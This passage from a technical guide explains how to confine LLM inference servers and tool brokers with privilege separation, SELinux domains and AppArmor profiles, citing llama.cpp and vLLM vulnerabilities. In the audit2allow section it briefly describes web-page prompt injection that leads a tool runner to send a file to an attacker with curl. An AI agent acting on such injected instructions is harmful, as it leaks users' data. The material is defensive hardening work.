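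Senges adds an AppArmor policy and sets no_new_privs, which stops execve from granting additional privileges. In steady operation, the only new program this setup needs is the small one that Podman runs inside the container as a health check.

The weakest point of the division is llama-server. nginx filters routes but forwards the body of a permitted request, and llama-server parses it in the same process that handles everyone's prompts. llama-server reserves a separate part of GPU memory for each of four simultaneous conversations. This keeps the model from mixing them up, but code inside the process could probably read all four. Senges also accepts that the container shares the host's kernel. Virtual machines would isolate the server more strongly, but he expected them to be slower and harder to manage.

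### Where llama.cpp runs its tools

Adding tools to a server like this one would reopen the question of who may start programs. In llama.cpp's *server*, a code change of August 2026, the developers extended the places in which llama-server's built-in tools can run:

| Runtime setting | Where the tools run | Can a client's request select it? |
|---|---|---|
| Docker or Podman image | A new container that llama-server creates | No |
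| Docker or Podman container ID | A container that is already running | Yes |
| SSH target | Another machine, under the target's account | Yes |

A container can hide the host's files from a tool and block its network access if the operator configures it to. SSH itself imposes no such limits. The developers call it "remoting rather than isolation" because the tools can do whatever the account on the other machine can do, including reading a company's source code if the account has access to it. Running the tools on another machine does keep them away from the inference worker's memory and the weights, which is useful if that machine is disposable and holds nothing valuable.

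A request to llama-server can name the runtime in a header, a field sent alongside the request's main content, so the server must restrict which runtimes can create containers. Whoever creates a container chooses its image and possibly its options, which can include access to host directories. A client with this power could create a container without effective limits. llama-server therefore lets only the runtime configured by the operator create containers. A tool call can attach to an existing container, whose limits somebody else has already set.

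llama-server now also rejects container IDs and SSH targets that start with a dash. Docker, Podman and SSH treat such arguments as options, so a specially chosen name could have changed what these programs did.

Even with valid names, a client may be able to choose a running container that belongs to another service, or an SSH target that the server's account can access. The server's account should therefore have access only to containers and machines intended for tools. A proxy can also delete the header from incoming requests, so that the operator chooses the container or SSH target.

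All these arrangements still require llama-server to have the right to spawn processes. It starts the Docker, Podman or SSH client as a child process, and the client runs the tool elsewhere. A kernel policy could limit llama-server to that one client program, but an intruder who controls llama-server can still start the client with different arguments and create a container with access to the host's files, as far as the account's rights allow. The rule against creating containers is part of llama-server's code, so the intruder can bypass it.

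Pirch and colleagues tested four agent systems and found that each enforced its file access rules at the same privilege level at which it processed input. An attacker who takes over the input processing is therefore no longer bound by those rules.

A separate broker can run tools so that the inference server doesn't have to. The operator leaves llama-server's built-in tools off, and the front end sends tool calls to the broker. The kernel can then deny every execve call llama-server makes after it starts. Only the broker can run the container client, and it takes the image, directories and network settings from its own configuration. An intruder in llama-server can still request a tool call but can't choose the container's options.

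### New channels to attack

Each split creates a channel between processes, which an intruder in one process can use to attack the next. OpenSSH keeps its channel simple. Each request begins with its length and a type number, and the monitor strictly checks the rest. vLLM has used much less safe channels between machines. Some versions read messages with pickle, a Python format that can run code hidden in the data when it is loaded, as unsafe model files can. Anyone able to send a message could therefore take over the receiving process.

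CVE-2025-30165 affected servers that used vLLM's older V0 engine with tensor parallelism across several machines, which splits the calculations for each layer of the model among them. The secondary machines read messages from the primary with pickle, so an intruder on the primary could take over all the others. Someone able to redirect traffic on the local network might be able to do the same without access to the primary. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026) lists versions from 0.5.2 up to, but not including, 0.10.0 as affected. The V0 engine had been off by default since 0.8.0, and the newer V1 engine did not have the flaw.

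vLLM's maintainers decided against repairing V0 because the repair would have required invasive changes to an engine that few people were likely to use in this way. They told operators to put the machines on a secure network. This keeps strangers out, but it doesn't protect the secondary machines from a compromised primary, which has to be on the same network.

A related flaw, CVE-2025-47277, affected only V0 servers that used PyNcclPipe to transfer the KV cache, the intermediate results that a model keeps to avoid recomputing earlier text. The operator could specify a private network address for these transfers, but the PyTorch library still listened on all network interfaces, and the receiving code used pickle. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*, the flaw was present from version 0.6.5 until version 0.8.5, which made the socket listen only on the private interface.

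Red Hat's *CVE-2025-47277* rates this flaw as moderate, partly because Red Hat's products restrict vLLM machines to an isolated network by default. The rating is reasonable for attackers on the internet, who cannot reach the socket, but less reassuring if an attacker already controls a machine on that network.

vLLM still describes all communication between machines as insecure by default and requires an isolated network for it. An operator should therefore plan for the possibility that an intruder on one machine of a vLLM group will reach the rest. Credentials for tools do not belong on any of them.

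A broker's channel can be much more restrictive because it carries only small messages. The broker can accept only plain data of a limited size, with a tool name from the fixed table and arguments that match that tool's schema, and close the connection if anything else arrives. It should never rebuild program objects from a message. The slowdown should also be small. Provos and colleagues attribute OpenSSH's negligible slowdown to the child and the monitor never exchanging large amounts of data, and most tool calls don't involve large amounts of data either.

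Splitting a service into more processes does not always make it more secure. Provos and colleagues considered adding a third process to OpenSSH to separate the encryption from the logged-in user's commands. They expected little benefit, because an attacker who exploited a bug there after logging in could usually run the same commands anyway. The extra process would also have required more data copying and coordination. Similarly, vLLM's engine core and GPU workers both handle all users' requests, so a strict boundary between them would protect much less than one between the API server and the weights.

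## SELinux: labels, domains and the right to execute

In the example service, only the tool broker and some tool runners need to start programs once the model has loaded. SELinux can enforce this limit because its rules can specify which program files each process may execute. Separate accounts cannot enforce it, because every account on an ordinary Linux system may execute the shell.

### Labels and rules

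SELinux keeps a label, the security context, for every process and file. An inference worker could have this one:

```
system_u:system_r:llm_worker_t:s0
```

Red Hat's *SELinux Contexts* explains the four fields:

- The user, system_u, is an SELinux identity and separate from the Linux account. It limits the roles a process can have.
- The role, system_r, limits the domains a process can enter.
- The type, llm_worker_t, is what nearly all rules refer to. The type of a process is also its domain.
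- The level, s0, can include categories, which are useful for keeping containers apart.

Under type enforcement, the kernel refuses every access that no rule allows. A typical rule looks like this:

```
allow llm_worker_t llm_weights_t:file read;
```

The rule `allow llm_worker_t llm_weights_t:file read;` lets processes of type `llm_worker_t` read files of type `llm_weights_t`. Here `file` is the object class and `read` is the permission. Directories, sockets and device files are separate classes, so the worker needs another rule to search the directory that contains the weights. The Gentoo Wiki lists 21 permissions for ordinary files, and newer kernels have added a few more.

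SELinux rules refer to labels, not program names. Gentoo Wiki's *SELinux/Type enforcement* explains that a rule might let processes labelled user_t execute files labelled bin_t, but no rule says that bash may execute ls. AppArmor uses file paths instead. An SELinux rule can also refer to a whole group of types, so searching a policy's source for llm_worker_t does not find everything the worker may do.

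A correct policy can still fail if a file has the wrong label. *The SELinux Notebook* (Haines, 2014) shows that a copied file gets the label of its new directory, whereas a moved file keeps its old one. If an operator downloads weights to a home directory and then moves them into place, the worker may be unable to read them. The restorecon command resets such labels to the policy's defaults.

SELinux can be enforcing a policy on a server and still leave the LLM service unconfined. Red Hat's default policy confines the services it has rules for, and these usually don't include a model server that somebody installed by hand. If an administrator starts the server from a shell, it will normally run in the domain unconfined_t. If it runs as a system service, it will often be in unconfined_service_t. The policy lets processes in either domain do almost anything. An administrator can easily check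 which domain a process is in with the command ps -eZ.

### What a process needs to start a program

A forked child inherits its parent's context, so it stays in the same domain. The domain normally changes only at execve. A process can also change its own domain by calling setcon, if the policy permits, but Haines notes that SELinux developers generally discourage this. The process keeps its memory across such a change, including any code an attacker has put there.

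Four permissions determine what happens at execve. Debian's *obj_perms_help.txt* and seedit's *Meaning of permissions in SELinux(Ver 1)* briefly define those that apply to files.

| Permission | Who needs it, and on what | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| execute | The current domain, on the program file | Opening the file as a program, or loading it as a shared library |
| execute_no_trans | The current domain, on the program file | Running the program without changing domain |
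| transition | The current domain, on the new domain | Changing to the new domain |
| entrypoint | The new domain, on the program file | Entering the new domain through this program |

The execute permission alone doesn't let a process run a file as a program. The process also needs either execute_no_trans, to stay in its current domain, or transition and entrypoint, to enter another. This matters for an inference worker, which needs execute on its shared libraries but should not be able to start another program.

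A type_transition rule selects the new domain by default but grants no access. *Domain Transition Analysis*, the help text of the policy analysis tool apol, explains that a program written for SELinux can instead request a particular domain for its next execve if it has the setexec permission. In both cases, the allow rules must permit the transition.

Red Hat illustrates this with passwd, the program for changing passwords. It runs in a domain that is allowed to write to the password file, and a process can enter that domain only by executing passwd. Processes in the domain can't execute any other application, so an attacker who took over passwd could change the password file but couldn't start a shell.

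Each pair of source domain and program label can have only one default domain. Haines used one program for two network gateways, each with its own domain, and the policy failed to install, so he requested one of the domains explicitly. A broker that launches different runners for web pages and spreadsheets has the same problem if both runners use one program file. Two copies of the file with different labels are probably a better solution, because the broker then doesn't need the setexec permission.

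A script's own label determines its domain, not the label of its interpreter, according to a comment in the kernel code that Smalley (2025), in *[PATCH v7 28/42] selinux*, modified. An operator who labels a Python script for the worker's domain therefore has to start the script directly. If the start command is "python3" followed by the script's name, the kernel executes Python, which then reads the script as a file.

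### A policy for the example service

The following rules cover program execution in the example service:

```
# Domains of the three processes
type llm_worker_t;
type llm_broker_t;
type llm_runner_t;

# Labels of the model files and the runner's program
type llm_weights_t;
type llm_runner_exec_t;

# Inference worker
allow llm_worker_t self:process fork;
allow llm_worker_t llm_weights_t:file { getattr open read map };

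# Tool broker
allow llm_broker_t self:process fork;
allow llm_broker_t llm_runner_exec_t:file { getattr open read execute };
allow llm_broker_t llm_runner_t:process transition;

# Tool runner
allow llm_runner_t llm_runner_exec_t:file { entrypoint getattr read execute map };
type_transition llm_broker_t llm_runner_exec_t:process llm_runner_t;
```

A working policy also needs rules for libraries, directories, sockets, the GPU and the initial start of each service. Policy authors usually write a transition with a macro such as domtrans_pattern, which expands to several rules like these. A sample module in the Debian Handbook uses this macro.

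No policy rule allows the worker to execute a shell. It may fork, but each copy stays in llm_worker_t with the same restrictions. If an attacker's code writes a new program to a temporary directory, the worker can't execute that either, unless somebody has added a rule allowing it for the directory's label.

The broker may execute only one kind of file, and only by entering the runner's domain. This transition is compulsory because the broker lacks execute_no_trans on the runner's file; the type_transition rule only makes it the default. The broker also lacks write access to the file, so an intruder in the broker can't replace the program.

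vLLM needs a slightly different arrangement because it executes Python during start-up to create its worker processes. SELinux rules do not expire once a process has finished starting. The operator can instead run the launcher in a domain that may execute Python, with a transition into llm_worker_t. The workers then never have the right to start a program. They do need the execute permission on the Python file, because the kernel loads it into their memory, but they can do without execute_no_trans.

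### A shell refused, a runner launched

Suppose that a malicious request exploits a bug in the worker and the attacker's code tries to start a shell:

1. The code forks, which the policy allows. The child also runs in llm_worker_t.
2. The child calls execve on /bin/sh. The file's permission bits let every user execute it.
3. SELinux looks for a rule that lets llm_worker_t execute files of type shell_exec_t, the usual label for shells. It finds none.
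4. The execve call fails with an error, and the kernel writes a denial record.

The attacker's code keeps running in the worker, as after any refused execve, but the rules above give it no network connection.

The denial record would look roughly like this:

```
type=AVC msg=audit(10/07/2026 12:00:00.123:842) : avc: denied { execute }
for pid=4127 comm=llm-worker name=bash dev="dm-0" ino=131204
scontext=system_u:system_r:llm_worker_t:s0
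tcontext=system_u:object_r:shell_exec_t:s0 tclass=file permissive=0
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| type=AVC | An SELinux access decision. AVC stands for access vector cache, where the kernel stores recent decisions |
| msg=audit(...) | The time, followed by a serial number shared by all records of the same event |
| denied { execute } | The missing permission |
| pid=4127 | The process that made the call, here the forked child |
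| comm=llm-worker | The name of that process |
| name=bash | The file it tried to execute. On many systems /bin/sh is a link to bash |
| dev, ino | The disk and the file's number on it |
| scontext | The context of the process |
| tcontext | The context of the file |
| tclass=file | The object class |
| permissive=0 | SELinux was enforcing the policy for this process and did not just log the violation |

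A process can change its own name, so an attacker can fake the comm field. The scontext field is more reliable because it comes from the kernel's label for the process. The record does not include the command's arguments, so an investigator can't tell from it what the shell would have done. A second record with the same serial number usually adds the parent's process ID, the user IDs and the path of the program that made the call.

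The broker's launch of a runner goes as follows:

1. The broker validates a tool call and forks. The child is still in llm_broker_t.
2. The child calls execve on the runner's program. SELinux finds the rule that lets llm_broker_t execute files of type llm_runner_exec_t.
3. SELinux finds the type_transition rule and selects llm_runner_t as the new domain.
4. It checks that the broker may make this transition and that the program is an entry point for the runner's domain.
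5. The kernel starts the program in llm_runner_t. SELinux rechecks the open files that the runner has inherited and closes those it may not use.

The last step partly solves the problem of inherited file descriptors. If the broker accidentally left a file of API keys open, the runner would lose access to it, provided the runner's domain cannot read such files. SELinux does not remove keys from environment variables, so the broker still has to do that.

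A successful launch produces no denial record, but an operator can log it by adding an auditallow rule, which records accesses that the policy permits.

### When no_new_privs blocks the transition

The no_new_privs flag, which keeps execve from adding privileges, also restricts domain transitions, because a new domain may have rights that the old one lacks. Since a kernel change by Smalley (2017), in *[PATCH v4] selinux*, a policy can permit a transition under the flag in two ways. It can grant the nnp_transition permission between the two domains, or it can declare the new domain bounded by the old one, meaning that its rights are a subset of the old domain's.

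Bounding would be a poor choice for the example service because the broker would need every right that any of its runners has, including access to users' spreadsheets. That would undo much of the privilege separation. Smalley made the same objection for system services in general, and introduced nnp_transition so that a parent would not need all the rights of its children.

The broker may well have the flag even if nobody set it deliberately. systemd, which starts the services on most Linux servers, sets it for any service that lacks CAP_SYS_ADMIN and uses one of several hardening options, such as SystemCallFilter or PrivateDevices. The example policy then needs another rule:

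```
allow llm_broker_t llm_runner_t:process2 nnp_transition;
```

Vrabec (2017) gives rules of this form for systemd services in Red Hat's policy.

If the rule is missing and the broker has explicitly requested the runner's domain, execve fails. If the transition is only a default, the kernel tries to run the program in the old domain instead. For example, in an April 2025 log from a bug report to Red Hat, a shell in the domain initrc_t started dmesg, the kernel denied nnp_transition to dmesg_t, and dmesg ran in initrc_t.

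In the example service, this fallback fails because the broker lacks execute_no_trans on the runner's file. No runner starts, and the operator soon notices. If the policy granted execute_no_trans, the runner would start with the broker's rights, including access to the broker's keys, and the service would seem to work normally.

SELinux can log a denial even when the program starts and the transition succeeds. Red Hat's *What is the meaning of "avc* shows a denied nosuid_transition, the similar permission for files on disks mounted with the nosuid option, even though the execve call succeeded and the process entered the new domain. Judging by Smalley's code, the likely explanation is that the kernel first checks the permission and logs that it is missing, then allows the transition anyway if the new domain is bounded by the old one.

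Smalley also warns that, with nnp_transition, the old process can install a seccomp filter, which restricts system calls, before it executes the new program. The filter stays in place and could make the new program misbehave. This is a minor concern when a broker launches a less trusted runner, but it would be a good reason not to let a runner launch anything more privileged than itself.

### Containers share a domain

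Most operators run their LLM server in a container instead of writing a domain for it. SELinux normally puts the containerized server in a general domain named container_t. The Linux distribution openSUSE (2023) publishes the source of such a container policy and updated it to version 2.230.0 in April 2024.

The policy lets a container fork, execute the files in its own image, and create and modify files with the container's own label. If the image contains a shell, SELinux doesn't stop a compromised inference worker from starting it, and it logs no denial because the policy allows the execve. The shell stays in container_t and can't read the host's private files.

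Building the image without a shell helps somewhat, but an intruder may be able to write another program into the container and run it. A read-only image mostly prevents this if the remaining writable directories are mounted with noexec.

The container policy also allows container_t to connect to any TCP port, so a worker that should have no network access needs something else to block it, such as Podman's settings in Synacktiv's server. The policy lets containers make memory both writable and executable as well. Many programs need this to compile code as they run, but it also makes injected machine code easier to run.

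If two containers both run in container_t, type enforcement treats them alike. Categories keep them apart. Red Hat explains that each container gets a unique pair of categories. The front end could have the level s0:c1,c2 and the worker s0:c3,c4, and their private files would have the same levels. SELinux then refuses the front end access to the worker's files even though the types match. Red Hat Enterprise Linux has 1,024 categories, which gives:

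1024 × 1023 / 2 = 523,776 pairs

A file with the plain level s0 has no categories, so every container may use it if the types match. Operators often label shared model files this way so that several workers can load them. They should then mount the files read-only, because SELinux would otherwise let one compromised worker alter the model for all the others. In Kubernetes, a system for managing containers on many machines, containers in the same group (a pod) normally share categories. If all four parts of the example service run in one pod, the categories don't separate them.

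Red Hat lists five container escapes from 2015 and 2016 that SELinux blocked, including one in runc, the program Docker uses to start containers. Red Hat sells SELinux-based systems, and its list covers only escapes through the file system, but it is still good evidence that the labels can stop an intruder when the container software has a bug. This evidence doesn't extend to kernel bugs, because SELinux is part of the kernel.

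Containers may eventually be able to load their own SELinux policies. The kernel change that Smalley proposed in August 2025 is part of a series that would give containers separate SELinux namespaces. The host's policy would still have to allow the container to execute a program, so a container could not use its own policy to escape the host's restrictions.

### Letting a container use the GPU

Containers often can't open the GPU under the default SELinux policy. In the Fedora Discussion thread *How to use Nvidia container-toolkit without disabling selinux?*, a user running Ollama in Podman found that it could reach the GPU only with the option `label=disable`, which removes the container's SELinux confinement. In openSUSE's policy, a container that starts without its own label runs by default in the `spc_t` domain, which is practically unconfined.

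There are several better ways to allow access:

| Setting | What containers can use | Default |
|---|---|---|
| container_use_dri_devices | Standard Linux graphics devices | On |
| container_use_xserver_devices | Devices with the label used for Nvidia GPUs | Off |
| container_use_devices | Any device that the operator mounts in the container | Off |
| A special domain such as nvidia_container_t | Nvidia GPUs, for selected containers only | Not installed |

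The three settings are SELinux booleans, which an administrator can turn on or off without rewriting the policy. openSUSE's policy has container_use_dri_devices and container_use_devices. The manual page of the container policy documents container_use_xserver_devices, which is mostly used for GPU acceleration.

An LLM may need access to more than a standard graphics device. On the Podman mailing list, a user reported that SELinux kept Python from reading and writing kfd, the device through which programs use AMD GPUs for computation. One reply recommended turning on container_use_devices.

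Even that setting did not always work. Dupont (2023) reported that it did not permit mapping an Nvidia device into memory, and Nvidia's test program crashed. Red Hat's *RHBA 2023:6328* (2023) lists the fix in version 2.221.0 of the container policy. An operator who gets a denial for "map" on an older system should update the policy before adding rules.

An SELinux boolean applies to all containers on the machine. If an operator turns on container_use_devices for the inference worker, SELinux also stops protecting devices from a tool runner in another container, though the runner still can't use devices that aren't mounted in its container. A separate domain avoids this and is worth the extra work for an LLM service with tools. Red Hat describes a policy module by Nvidia that adds such a domain, nvidia_container_t, which the operator selects only for containers that need a GPU.

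### Learning a policy from the log

Few people can list in advance every file an inference server opens. Operators therefore often derive a policy from a trial run:

1. They give the server its own domain and make that domain permissive. SELinux then logs violations by the server but allows them, while it continues to enforce the policy for everything else.
2. They run the server with every type of request it will have to handle.
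3. They use audit2allow, a tool that turns denial records into allow rules.
4. They review the rules, install them and switch the domain to enforcing.

Permissive mode speeds this up because the server doesn't stop at the first missing permission. But it provides no protection, so the trial should not involve real users or untrusted models.

The resulting rules permit what happened during the trial, including things that should not have happened. If a web page injected instructions that led a tool runner to send a file to an attacker with curl, audit2allow produces rules that allow the runner to do it again. The rules also leave out any access the server did not attempt during the trial. If the inference software needs unusual access to recover from a GPU error months later, the policy may block the recovery.

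The rules can even permit more than what happened, because they apply to labels. Suppose that the worker ran a compiler while preparing GPU code. On Red Hat's systems, compilers usually have the label bin_t, so audit2allow would propose something like this:

```
allow llm_worker_t bin_t:file { execute execute_no_trans };
```

This also allows the worker to run Python, curl and most other ordinary programs on the machine. The operator can compile the code beforehand, or give the compiler a separate label and domain.

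When a service can't execute a file, the solution is sometimes to correct the file's label rather than add a rule. Gentoo Wiki's *SELinux/Tutorials/How does a process get into a certain context* attributes most such failures on Gentoo to a wrong label, often lib_t where it should be bin_t. A Python installation in an unusual directory could easily be mislabelled this way. Using audit2allow to let the service execute everything labelled lib_t would weaken the policy and leave the label wrong.

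udica generates a policy for a container from the container's configuration. It reads the container's mounted directories, ports and capabilities, then adds rules for them to a general template. AlmaLinux installs such templates with its container policy. Because udica uses the configuration rather than behaviour recorded in a trial run, an attack during a trial doesn't add permissions to the policy. However, the policy will be too permissive if the configuration is, for example when the operator has mounted a whole home directory and udica writes rules for all of it. The basic template also resembles the normal container domain, so the container can usually still execute any program in its image.

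An operator should search the finished policy for unwanted rules before relying on it. The sesearch command can list every file type that llm_worker_t may execute without a transition, including those it may execute through membership in a group. This list should be empty. The tool described in *sepolicy-transition(8)* lists all domains that a given domain can enter, and apol can also search in reverse for the domains that can enter a given one. For the example service, a reverse search from llm_runner_t should find only the broker.

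### Denials without a record

SELinux policies can contain dontaudit rules, which stop the kernel from logging certain denials, though it still refuses the access. Policy authors use these rules because ordinary programs often request access they don't need, and records of these harmless denials would make the important ones hard to find.

openSUSE's container policy has many of them. One hides the denials that occur routinely when the container software starts a container, because the policy doesn't let the new process inherit certain settings. Another applies when a container tries to write to files of type usermodehelper_t. Some of these files determine which programs the kernel itself starts as root, so an intruder trying to escape from a container might well write to them. SELinux blocks the attempt, but with this rule the operator gets no denial record of it.

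An operator can create the same problem in a policy for an LLM server. Python's ctypes library sometimes tries to run a compiler just to locate a shared library. If the worker does this at each start, the log fills with denials, and it is tempting to add a rule like this:

```
dontaudit llm_worker_t bin_t:file execute;
```

The dontaudit rule keeps denied attempts to run the compiler out of the log, but it also hides an attacker's attempt to run curl or a second copy of Python, because all three files have the same label. Alerts based on logged denials would therefore miss the attack. If the operator gives the compiler its own label, a dontaudit rule can cover the compiler alone.

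The command `semodule -DB` rebuilds the policy without its dontaudit rules, and `semodule -B` restores them. Turning the rules off is useful when testing a new policy, because a hidden denial can make a server fail with no explanation in the log. It is also useful when investigating a suspected intrusion, although it can't recover earlier hidden denials, because the kernel never logged them.

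## AppArmor: profiles based on file paths

AppArmor can also keep an inference worker from starting a shell, but it identifies files by path instead of by label. The operator writes a profile, a text file that lists the paths, capabilities and kinds of network access a program may use. By default, the kernel refuses anything the profile doesn't allow.

### How a profile attaches to a program

A profile usually has a name and the path of a program. When an unconfined process executes the file at that path, the new program runs under the profile, and so do any children it forks. If several profiles match, the kernel generally picks the one with the most specific path. If the kernel can't determine which one to use, it blocks the program from starting, according to the AppArmor 5.0 manual.

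Because a profile attaches at execve, loading one does not confine a worker that is already running. The operator has to restart the worker.

Attachment by path doesn't suit a Python server such as vLLM, because the kernel executes the Python interpreter. A profile for the interpreter's path would also confine many unrelated Python programs. The operator can instead write a named profile without a path and have systemd apply it to the service.

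A profile can be in one of several modes:

- In enforce mode, the default, the kernel refuses and logs any access that no rule allows.
- In complain mode, the kernel allows such access but still logs it. Explicit deny rules usually remain in force.
- In kill mode, the kernel refuses the access and also kills the process that attempted it.

Kill mode usually doesn't stop an attacker's code from running after a refused execve, because the code tends to fork before it calls execve and the kernel kills only the child. Kill mode can also end the worker for accessing a harmless file that the operator forgot to list.

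### Permissions and execution modes

A file rule consists of a path and some letters. The letter r allows reading, w allows writing, and m allows a process to map the file into memory as executable code, which it needs to do with shared libraries. None of these lets a process start the file as a program. That requires an execution mode:

| Mode | Profile of the new program | If that profile doesn't exist |
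|---|---|---|
| ix | The caller's own profile | Does not apply |
| px | A separate profile | The kernel refuses the execve |
| cx | A child profile, defined inside the caller's profile | The kernel refuses the execve |
| ux | None, so the program runs unconfined | Does not apply |

With the modes pix and cix, a program runs under the caller's profile if the target profile is missing. With pux and cux, it runs unconfined instead, so a tool runner can end up with no AppArmor restrictions if its profile fails to load.

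The capitalised modes Px, Cx and Ux also clear environment variables such as LD_PRELOAD, which could make the new program load an attacker's library, but they don't remove API keys from the environment.

In the example service, the tool broker needs one execution rule:

```
/usr/local/bin/tool-runner Px -> llm-runner,
```

An execute rule in the broker's profile lets the broker start the runner's program, but only under the profile llm-runner, much like a domain transition in SELinux. If the broker needs different profiles for the web page and spreadsheet tools, it can request one just before execve, so both tools can share one program file. A change_profile rule limits which profiles the broker may request.

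The no_new_privs flag can also block profile changes in AppArmor. When the flag is set, AppArmor allows a change only if it can verify that the new restrictions are at least as tight as the old ones. A separate runner profile will often fail this test, so the operator should check whether systemd has set the flag on the broker.

If no execution rule matches a program, the kernel refuses the execve and logs it. The order of the rules does not matter. Allow rules add up, and a deny rule overrides them unless the operator has given an allow rule a higher numeric priority. A profile can therefore allow everything except a few denied actions, though this protects only against what its author thought to deny.

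The kernel does not log what a deny rule blocks unless the rule also contains the word "audit". If a profile already lacks permission to run the shell, adding a deny rule for it gives little extra protection and stops the kernel from logging the denied attempts.

### Synacktiv's rules for llama.cpp

Senges published part of the AppArmor policy for Synacktiv's server. It is an abstraction, a file of rules for other profiles to include.

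| Rules | Effect |
|---|---|
| deny capability, for sys_admin, sys_module, sys_rawio, sys_ptrace, mac_admin and mac_override | Refuse six of root's powers, even if another rule allows them |
| mr on the system's library directories | Lets llama-server read libraries and load their code |
| mr or r on files for Vulkan and Nvidia's driver | Lets it use the GPU through Vulkan, an alternative to CUDA |
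| rw on /dev/nvidiactl and /dev/nvidia0 | Lets it use the control device and the first GPU |
| rw on /sys/devices/pci0000:00 | Apparently meant to give access to the hardware's entry in the kernel's device tree |
| owner, with r on the home directory and rw on its contents | Lets it use files there that belong to its own user |
| r on /var/lib/models and its contents | Lets it read the weights but not change them |

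The six capability rules deny some of the powers that could undermine AppArmor, such as loading code into the kernel or changing the security policy. llama-server runs as an ordinary user and shouldn't have these powers anyway, so the rules are a second line of defence. Senges values AppArmor partly because it reports denied access, but these rules lack the keyword "audit", so AppArmor doesn't log what they deny.

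Some of the library rules for Vulkan and Nvidia are redundant because the general rule for /usr/lib/x86_64-linux-gnu already covers them. The rules for the PCI device, the home directory and /var/lib/models probably match nothing, because they have no final slash and AppArmor adds one to the path when it checks a directory. The rules for the contents of the last two directories don't have this problem.

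The paths cause a bigger problem, because AppArmor checks a file's path inside the container. Podman mounts the weights there at /models and the socket directory at /run/llama-cpp, so the rules for /var/lib/models and the home directory would work for a llama-server running directly on the host but not for this one. To load its model, the containerised server needs another rule that allows access to /models.

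The file neither allows nor blocks a shell, since none of its lines contains an execution mode, so the result depends on the profile that includes it. Senges shows that llama-server runs in enforce mode under a profile named "container" but doesn't print that profile. If the profile has no rule that lets a shell run, the kernel refuses the shell. If it allows all file access, the shell starts. AppArmor would then also allow writes to the weights despite their r rule, because allow rules add up, and only the read-only mount would protect them.

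### A profile for the inference worker

The following profile could confine an inference worker that runs directly on the host and uses Vulkan:

```
abi <abi/3.0>,
include <tunables/global>

profile llm-worker /usr/local/bin/llm-worker {
  include <abstractions/base>

  # The worker's own program
  /usr/local/bin/llm-worker mr,

  # The weights
  /var/lib/models/ r,
  /var/lib/models/** r,

  # Vulkan configuration and the GPU
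  /usr/share/vulkan/** r,
  /usr/share/nvidia/** r,
  /usr/share/glvnd/** r,
  /dev/nvidiactl rw,
  /dev/nvidia0 rw,

  # The socket shared with the front end
  network unix stream,
  /run/llm/worker.sock rw,
}
```

The file abstractions/base ships with AppArmor and covers common needs such as the standard libraries. A worker may need a few more files, depending on its driver, and a trial in complain mode will show which ones. The profile has no rule for internet connections and no execution mode.

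Suppose that an attacker's code in the worker tries to start a shell, as in the SELinux example:

1. The code forks. The child is also under llm-worker.
2. The child calls execve on /bin/sh, and the permission bits allow it.
3. The kernel follows the links to the actual file. On a current Debian system, this is /usr/bin/dash.
4. AppArmor looks for an execution rule for /usr/bin/dash in llm-worker and finds none.
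5. The execve call fails, and the kernel writes a denial record.

The record would look roughly like this:

```
type=1400 audit(1791374400.123:842): apparmor="DENIED" operation="exec"
profile="llm-worker" name="/usr/bin/dash" pid=4127 comm="llm-worker"
requested_mask="x" denied_mask="x" fsuid=990 ouid=0
```

The name field contains the full path of the shell, which is easier to interpret than the short name and file number in an SELinux record. The last two fields contain the user IDs of the process and the file's owner. In complain mode, the record would contain "ALLOWED" instead, and the shell would run.

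Some denied spawns in such a log come from legitimate software. When Senges started llama.cpp with CUDA, Nvidia's software tried to run modprobe, the program that loads kernel modules, because the nvidia-uvm module was missing. An operator who sees this denial should load the module at boot. Adding a rule that lets the worker run modprobe would be much worse.

vLLM needs a second profile for its launcher, because it starts its workers by executing Python. The launcher's profile can allow Python with the mode Px and llm-worker as the target. The worker's profile then needs mr on Python and its libraries, but still no execution mode.

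### The default container profile

Docker applies a profile named docker-default to every container unless the operator chooses another or starts the container as privileged. containerd, which runs containers on many servers, has a copy of the profile in its source code. The profile allows all network access, capabilities and file access, except that it denies mounting file systems and writing to many of the kernel's control files in /proc and /sys.

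The rule for file access consists of the single word "file". In 2012, AppArmor's developers debated whether it should also allow execution. The version under discussion granted all file permissions, including execution with ix. One developer, John Johansen, thought it odd that access to all files would include the right to execute them. Beattie (2012), in *File rule question*, replied that the right to execute files added little to the right to write them and load them as code, except for programs that run with their owner's rights.

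The default profile therefore does not stop a compromised inference worker from starting a shell that is in its container image. The shell runs under the same profile, and the kernel logs no denial. SELinux's container_t has the same outcome. Both defaults mainly protect the host from the container, so an operator who wants to ban spawning has to write a stricter policy.

Docker documents a custom profile for the web server nginx that shows how hard it is to block programs with deny rules. The profile allows all file access, then denies the shells sh and dash and the program top. In the demonstration, all three fail to start. The programs ping and touch start, and fail only when they try to use the network or write a file. The profile has no deny rule for bash, so an attacker could use that shell instead. On distributions where /bin is a link to /usr/bin, the rules for /bin/sh and /bin/dash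 wouldn't match, because AppArmor checks the path after following links.

A profile like llm-worker avoids these gaps because it doesn't allow any program to be run. To use it in a container, the operator must change its paths to match those inside the container and select the profile by name when starting the container. Docker ignores any program path in the profile's heading and applies the rules to everything in the container.

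According to *Using custom apparmor profiles with Docker containers*, a page from AppArmor's wiki, a profile does not stop Docker from starting a container's first program, or a program that an administrator starts with docker exec, though it does restrict what they do afterwards. A worker whose profile has no execution rules can therefore still start. But if the image launches the worker through a shell, the shell will start and then be unable to execute the worker. Naming the worker's program directly in the image avoids this problem.

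Since version 29.8, Docker Engine can also generate docker-default from an operator's own template. If AppArmor rejects the new profile, Docker keeps running with the old one, so the operator has to check the log after the restart. Changing the default affects every container that uses it, including tool runners that need to start programs, so a separate profile for the inference worker is usually better.

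### Paths and labels in difficult cases

AppArmor and SELinux can reach different decisions about the same file when its name or location changes.

SELinux usually handles renamed files better than AppArmor because a file keeps its label when its name changes, whereas an AppArmor path rule may no longer match it. Moby, the open-source project behind Docker, changed its treatment of privileged containers because of this weakness. The host's AppArmor profiles applied to programs inside these containers, and a process could avoid the profile for /usr/sbin/tcpdump by moving the program to another path. A profile that allows only listed programs is less vulnerable, because a renamed shell still has no rule allowing it to run. AppArmor works better when an administrator moves new weights into the model directory, because the worker can read them without anyone having to correct a label.

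A hard link is a second name for the same file. SELinux attaches its label to the file, so the same rules apply whichever name a process uses. AppArmor applies the rules for the name, so a process could have more access through one name than through the other. To prevent this, AppArmor lets a confined process create a link only if its profile permits the link and the new name gives it no additional rights. If the new name has an execution rule, it must match the original's exactly. This check works well against the confined process, but an unconfined process can still create a link that gives the confined process too much access.

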